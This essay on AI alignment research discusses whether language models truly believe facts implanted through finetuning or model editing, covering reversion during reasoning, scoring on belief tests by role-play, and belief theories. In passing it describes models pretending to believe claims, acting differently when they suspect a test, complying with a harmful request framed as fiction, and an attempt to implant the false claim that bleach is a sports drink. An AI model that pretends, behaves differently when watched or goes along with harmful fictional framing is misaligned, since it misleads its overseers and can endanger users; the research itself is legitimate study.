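Models often give up claims they learned in ordinary training when challenged, so giving up a claim under pressure doesn't prove that a model never believed it. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, finetuned Llama 3.3 70B to answer as historical figures such as Charles Darwin. They inserted a claim into the conversation as if the model had just made it, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

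| Claim | Share the model stood by |
|---|---|
| True today, and the figure would have accepted it | 64.9% |
| False today, but the figure would have believed it | 14.2% |
| False today, and the figure would have rejected it | 0.5% |

A false claim of the second kind is that an invisible aether carries light waves. The model gave up more than a third of the true claims after a single vague objection, so a low survival rate for implanted facts means little without the rate for ordinary facts under the same pressure. Here the comparison is still evidence that the model didn't believe in the aether, since it defended true claims more than four times as often. However, these models were playing a role, and a challenge from a user differs from a long chain of thought.

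Models also lose beliefs that new information doesn't affect. This happened often in *AGM-Bench*, a test of how seven language models revise beliefs in 2,400 invented scenarios. The models also held on to information that the scenario had retracted. Two early reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled single revisions better than ordinary chat models, but their performance declined faster over repeated revisions. If reasoning models lose unrelated beliefs in this way, some implanted facts may disappear through the same errors.

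### Instructions that ask for doubt

The second premise requires that the model itself gives up the claim on reflection, but in some tests the prompt practically tells it to. Slocum and colleagues used a warning that asks for "what you actually believe, not what you were taught", which assumes that the two differ. A cooperative model would therefore look for an answer that contradicts its recent training, whatever it believed.

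Sutradhar and Roger's push-back test goes further, because in its last turn the user reports that authoritative references state the opposite and adds, "Correct yourself." A model that then retracts its claim may have stopped believing it, or may only be following the instruction.

Researchers could measure the effect of such instructions by applying them to facts the model learned in ordinary training. If a warning made a model abandon 30 of 100 ordinary truths and 35 of 100 implanted facts, the warning's general effect would account for most of the loss of implanted facts.

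This objection is weaker against the experiments on edited Qwen3-32B, where the researchers compared the model's answers to the same questions with reasoning on and off. The model returned to its old facts without a user telling it that it was wrong. These results support the second premise much better than the push-back results do, but the conclusion still depends on the first premise.

### Three accounts of belief

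Slocum and colleagues base their tests partly on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the view that we can attribute beliefs to anything when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Smith and colleagues apply this view to language models, holding that a model has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief.

By this standard, whether a model believes a fact that reverts depends on how people use the model. Suppose it gives 450°F in 95% of direct answers and in 10% of answers after reasoning, and otherwise gives 350°F. In a chat service where 80% of answers are direct, attributing a belief in 450°F to the model predicts

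0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 10% = 78%

of its answers. In a service where only 10% of answers are direct, it predicts

0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 10% = 18.5%.

Predicting that the model will answer 450°F without reasoning and 350°F with it is correct at least 90% of the time in both services. The model is therefore best described as having a belief that depends on context, and identifying one temperature it "really" believes would not improve the predictions.

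Smith and colleagues point out two further difficulties. We can usually infer what an animal believes from what it does because we know roughly what it wants, such as food or safety. It's much less clear what a language model wants, if anything. A chat model also can only act by producing text. If a baker tells you 350°F but sets the oven to 450°F, you can tell which temperature they probably believe is right. When a chat model contradicts itself, we only have its statements to compare. Tasks with real tools would help, because a model that controls an oven has to act by setting a temperature.

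Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider internal representations as well as dispositions to act. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, also look inside the model, because they doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs. They propose four standards for a representation that counts as a belief:

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right about settled facts that the model should know.
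- *Coherence*: it stays consistent when researchers rephrase, negate or combine claims.
- *Uniformity*: researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects.
- *Use*: it helps to determine what the model outputs.

A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. The accuracy standard allows for false beliefs, because it applies only to a set of facts we expect the model to get right. One contradiction doesn't rule out belief either, because people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent.

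On this account, the same two answers could come from quite different states of the model.

| Represented as true in the direct answer | Represented as true after reasoning | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 450°F | 350°F | The model changed its mind |
| 350°F | 350°F | The direct answer was a learned response |
| 450°F | 450°F | The model kept its belief but answered against it |

Only the second row fits the conclusion that the model never believed the fact. In the third, the model would still have the representation but no longer use it to answer. To tell the rows apart, researchers need a reliable way to read the representation, which is hard to get. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a test of common facts, the accuracy of one kind of truth probe fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

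Hase and colleagues question whether a model has a single set of beliefs. It learned from text by many authors, so it may be better to think of it as a simulator of different people. A typical edit, such as one that places Seattle's Space Needle in London, doesn't specify whose belief should change and gives no source or evidence. A short question might then lead the model to answer as one kind of author, while a long chain of thought leads it to write as another. Training that rewards truthful answers could give a model views of its own, but nobody knows how much it does.

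Hase and colleagues conclude that when an edit doesn't carry over to a new context, the cause could be the editing method, the model's limited ability to keep its beliefs consistent, or a tendency to imitate its training text. Reversion by itself doesn't distinguish between these causes. For drastic falsehoods, it's also unclear what a rational model should do. Their example is a moon made of cheese, which would change the history of the solar system in ways nobody can work out. An inverse cube law of gravity raises the same problem.

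Premise 1 is therefore too strong if it requires a belief to survive every kind of reflection. A weaker version is more reasonable: the more contexts in which a model abandons a claim, compared with claims it learned in ordinary training, the less it believes that claim. Reversion then means we should attribute less belief to the model, but it doesn't show that the model never believed the claim.

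### Facts that survive reasoning

A model that keeps giving the implanted answer after reasoning does not necessarily believe the fact either. It could be pretending, and reasoning may only help it to keep pretending.

In addition to ordinary finetuning, Sturgeon and colleagues tried character training, a more thorough method that trained Llama on a written description of a figure's worldview and on reflections in the figure's own voice. The model then defended 62% of the figure's false beliefs when challenged, and reasoned consistently from them in 70% of cases. Yet a truth probe's readings for these claims moved only about 12% of the way from the typical reading for false statements to the typical reading for true ones. Either the probe missed part of the change, or a model can defend and reason from a claim that it still mostly represents as false.

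An independent replication of Wang and colleagues' experiments in 2025 showed that a model can easily pass tests of belief by pretending. The researcher trained Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 synthetic documents claiming that honey spoils quickly because of its high sugar content, when in fact the sugar helps preserve it. The model then scored between 48% and 78% on the four standard tests.

The researcher then tried to get the same scores from the original model with prompts alone. Just stating the honey claim worked poorly on most of the tests. Adding ten examples of answers that went along with absurd claims, such as Alexis de Tocqueville being the first US president, raised the scores above those of the finetuned model on all four tests. When a system prompt told the original model to pretend that the honey claim was true and to answer every question accordingly, the model scored 100% on all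 four.

Nobody would say this model believed that honey spoils quickly. A model can therefore score perfectly on the tests without holding the belief, even though the side-by-side comparison requires reasoning about which account is true.

A fair objection is that the tests assume the model answers sincerely, and an instruction to pretend deliberately breaks this assumption. But researchers also use the tests to develop better ways of implanting facts. If they keep whichever method scores highest, they may end up with one that works by making the model play along. This could easily happen, since Slocum and colleagues chose system prompts by how they scored on the side-by-side comparison.

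### Does scrutiny expose pretending?

Slocum and colleagues tested the role-play explanation by giving a model the false story and telling it to pretend it was true. The model scored well on open-ended questions and on the two-option multiple-choice test, but did poorly once they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. Models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept asserting their implanted facts under such instructions. Slocum and colleagues conclude that these models weren't simply pretending.

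In the honey experiment, however, the model kept pretending under pressure. The score stayed at or near 100% when the system prompt also warned about finetuning on something false, or stated the true fact. The wording of the warnings may explain the difference. The one Slocum and colleagues used included a request for the model's actual beliefs, which cancels an instruction to pretend. A warning only about finetuning doesn't cancel it, and this model hadn't been finetuned anyway. Scrutiny's ability to expose pretending may therefore depend on whether the prompt clearly tells the model to stop.

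The reply is good evidence that document training doesn't work like a prompt to pretend. It's weaker evidence that the model didn't learn to pretend during training, because a document-trained model has no instruction in its prompt that a later one could cancel. It also doesn't cover the least plausible facts, which document-trained models often gave up when they had to criticise a text. But synthetic documents never ask the model to pretend, and training on chats that did ask it to pretend left no lasting belief. So the model may still have learned to pretend, but nothing in the document training obviously encourages it.

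### Beliefs that would cause harm

The researcher who ran the honey experiment proposed a test that might distinguish belief from role-play. Chat models learn to avoid causing harm, so a model that only pretends to believe something should drop the pretence when a user could get hurt. A model that truly holds the belief would see no danger.

This test used the false claim that bleach is an effective sports drink because it replaces the electrolytes lost in sweat. Drinking bleach actually causes chemical burns. The researcher trained Llama on another 10,000 documents and asked questions in which a user clearly planned to drink undiluted bleach, for instance because no sports drink was available. The prompt to pretend scored highest, at only 20%, although a model that sincerely believed the claim should have scored higher.

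The researcher's main explanation was that the model had received too little training for such an extreme claim. A reader of the results suspected the training documents, because the model also did very badly on the open-ended questions and the side-by-side comparison. Another language model, Qwen, had helped write the documents. If Qwen tended to avoid promoting bleach, some documents may never have stated the claim clearly, or may have contradicted it later. Training would then have implanted little belief to test. The reader suggested filtering the documents or choosing a claim that is harmless until someone combines it with something else. For example, if a model had learned that uranium is lighter than air, one could ask it whether it's safe to jump off a building on a uranium surfboard.

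The bleach result is therefore weak evidence about whether SDF implants beliefs. Slocum and colleagues' harm scenarios are more informative, because document-trained models kept moderately plausible facts in them more often than models told to pretend the facts were true.

But even a high score on such a test wouldn't prove belief, because models sometimes act harmfully while playing a role. In an informal trial, the same researcher gave DeepSeek-R1 a scenario written for Claude. R1 complied with a harmful request even when the prompt labelled the scenario as fiction and R1 acknowledged this in its reasoning.

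### Beliefs that nobody implanted

Context can also change beliefs that a model acquired in the ordinary way. Smith and colleagues used a system prompt to tell Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini kept to this identity under most questioning, and usually gave it up only when they presented convincing evidence or used prompts close to a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's training).

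Smith and colleagues argue that this is more than obedience to the system prompt. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. When another prompt gave it the role of a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House, it almost always dropped the role after a user said it could stop role-playing. They suggest that a plausible prompt can change what a model believes, while an implausible one leads it to play a role.

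Smith and colleagues consider language models' beliefs in general far less stable across contexts than those of people or animals. If they are right, the argument from reversion would rule out too many beliefs. Gemini, for example, gives its real name in one context and another name in the next, so by the same reasoning it never believed that it was Gemini.

Sutradhar and Roger are similarly cautious about facts concerning a model's own situation, such as whether it is being tested. They measured only whether such facts changed the model's behaviour and don't claim that the model believed them, because it might just have gone along with what it was told.

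### When a truthful answer counts as a lie

This uncertainty causes practical problems in experiments that assume a model believes an implanted fact. Suppose researchers implant a baking temperature of 450°F to test a lie detector. They ask the model about baking temperatures 100 times, sometimes with an incentive to lie, and score 450°F as honest and 350°F as a lie. But in 40 cases, the model reasons first and comes to believe the reference fact, 350°F, again. The invented numbers below show what could happen.

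| Belief when answering | Model says 450°F | Model says 350°F |
|---|---|---|
| 450°F | 40 honest answers, scored as honest | 20 lies, scored as lies |
| 350°F | 10 lies, scored as honest | 30 honest answers, scored as lies |

The model lied 30 times, but the researchers count 50 lies. A perfect lie detector would flag the 30 real lies and match the researchers' labels in only 60 of 100 cases. A useless detector that flagged every mention of 350°F would match all 100 labels, so the researchers would choose it over the perfect one.

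Reversion can also mislead researchers who want to learn how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. If they implant that belief and the model loses it while reasoning, the model may behave well because it suspects a test. The researchers would then wrongly conclude that it behaves well when it thinks it is unobserved.

Checking the belief beforehand helps only if the check resembles the experiment. A model's answer to a direct question about baking can't confirm what it believes after 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Researchers could question the model in the same mode and with the same length of reasoning as in the experiment, give it no incentive to lie, and exclude facts that revert. But adding the incentive later also changes the context, and the model's answers then no longer reliably show what it believes.

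Smith and colleagues suggest that researchers might get around this problem by studying beliefs that affect more than what a model says. In one earlier experiment, researchers trained models to believe that the user had a particular gender and to avoid revealing this. The belief still influenced how the models behaved, so the researchers could check for it without relying on the models' statements. The method works only for beliefs with such side effects, and the models might still have been playing a role.
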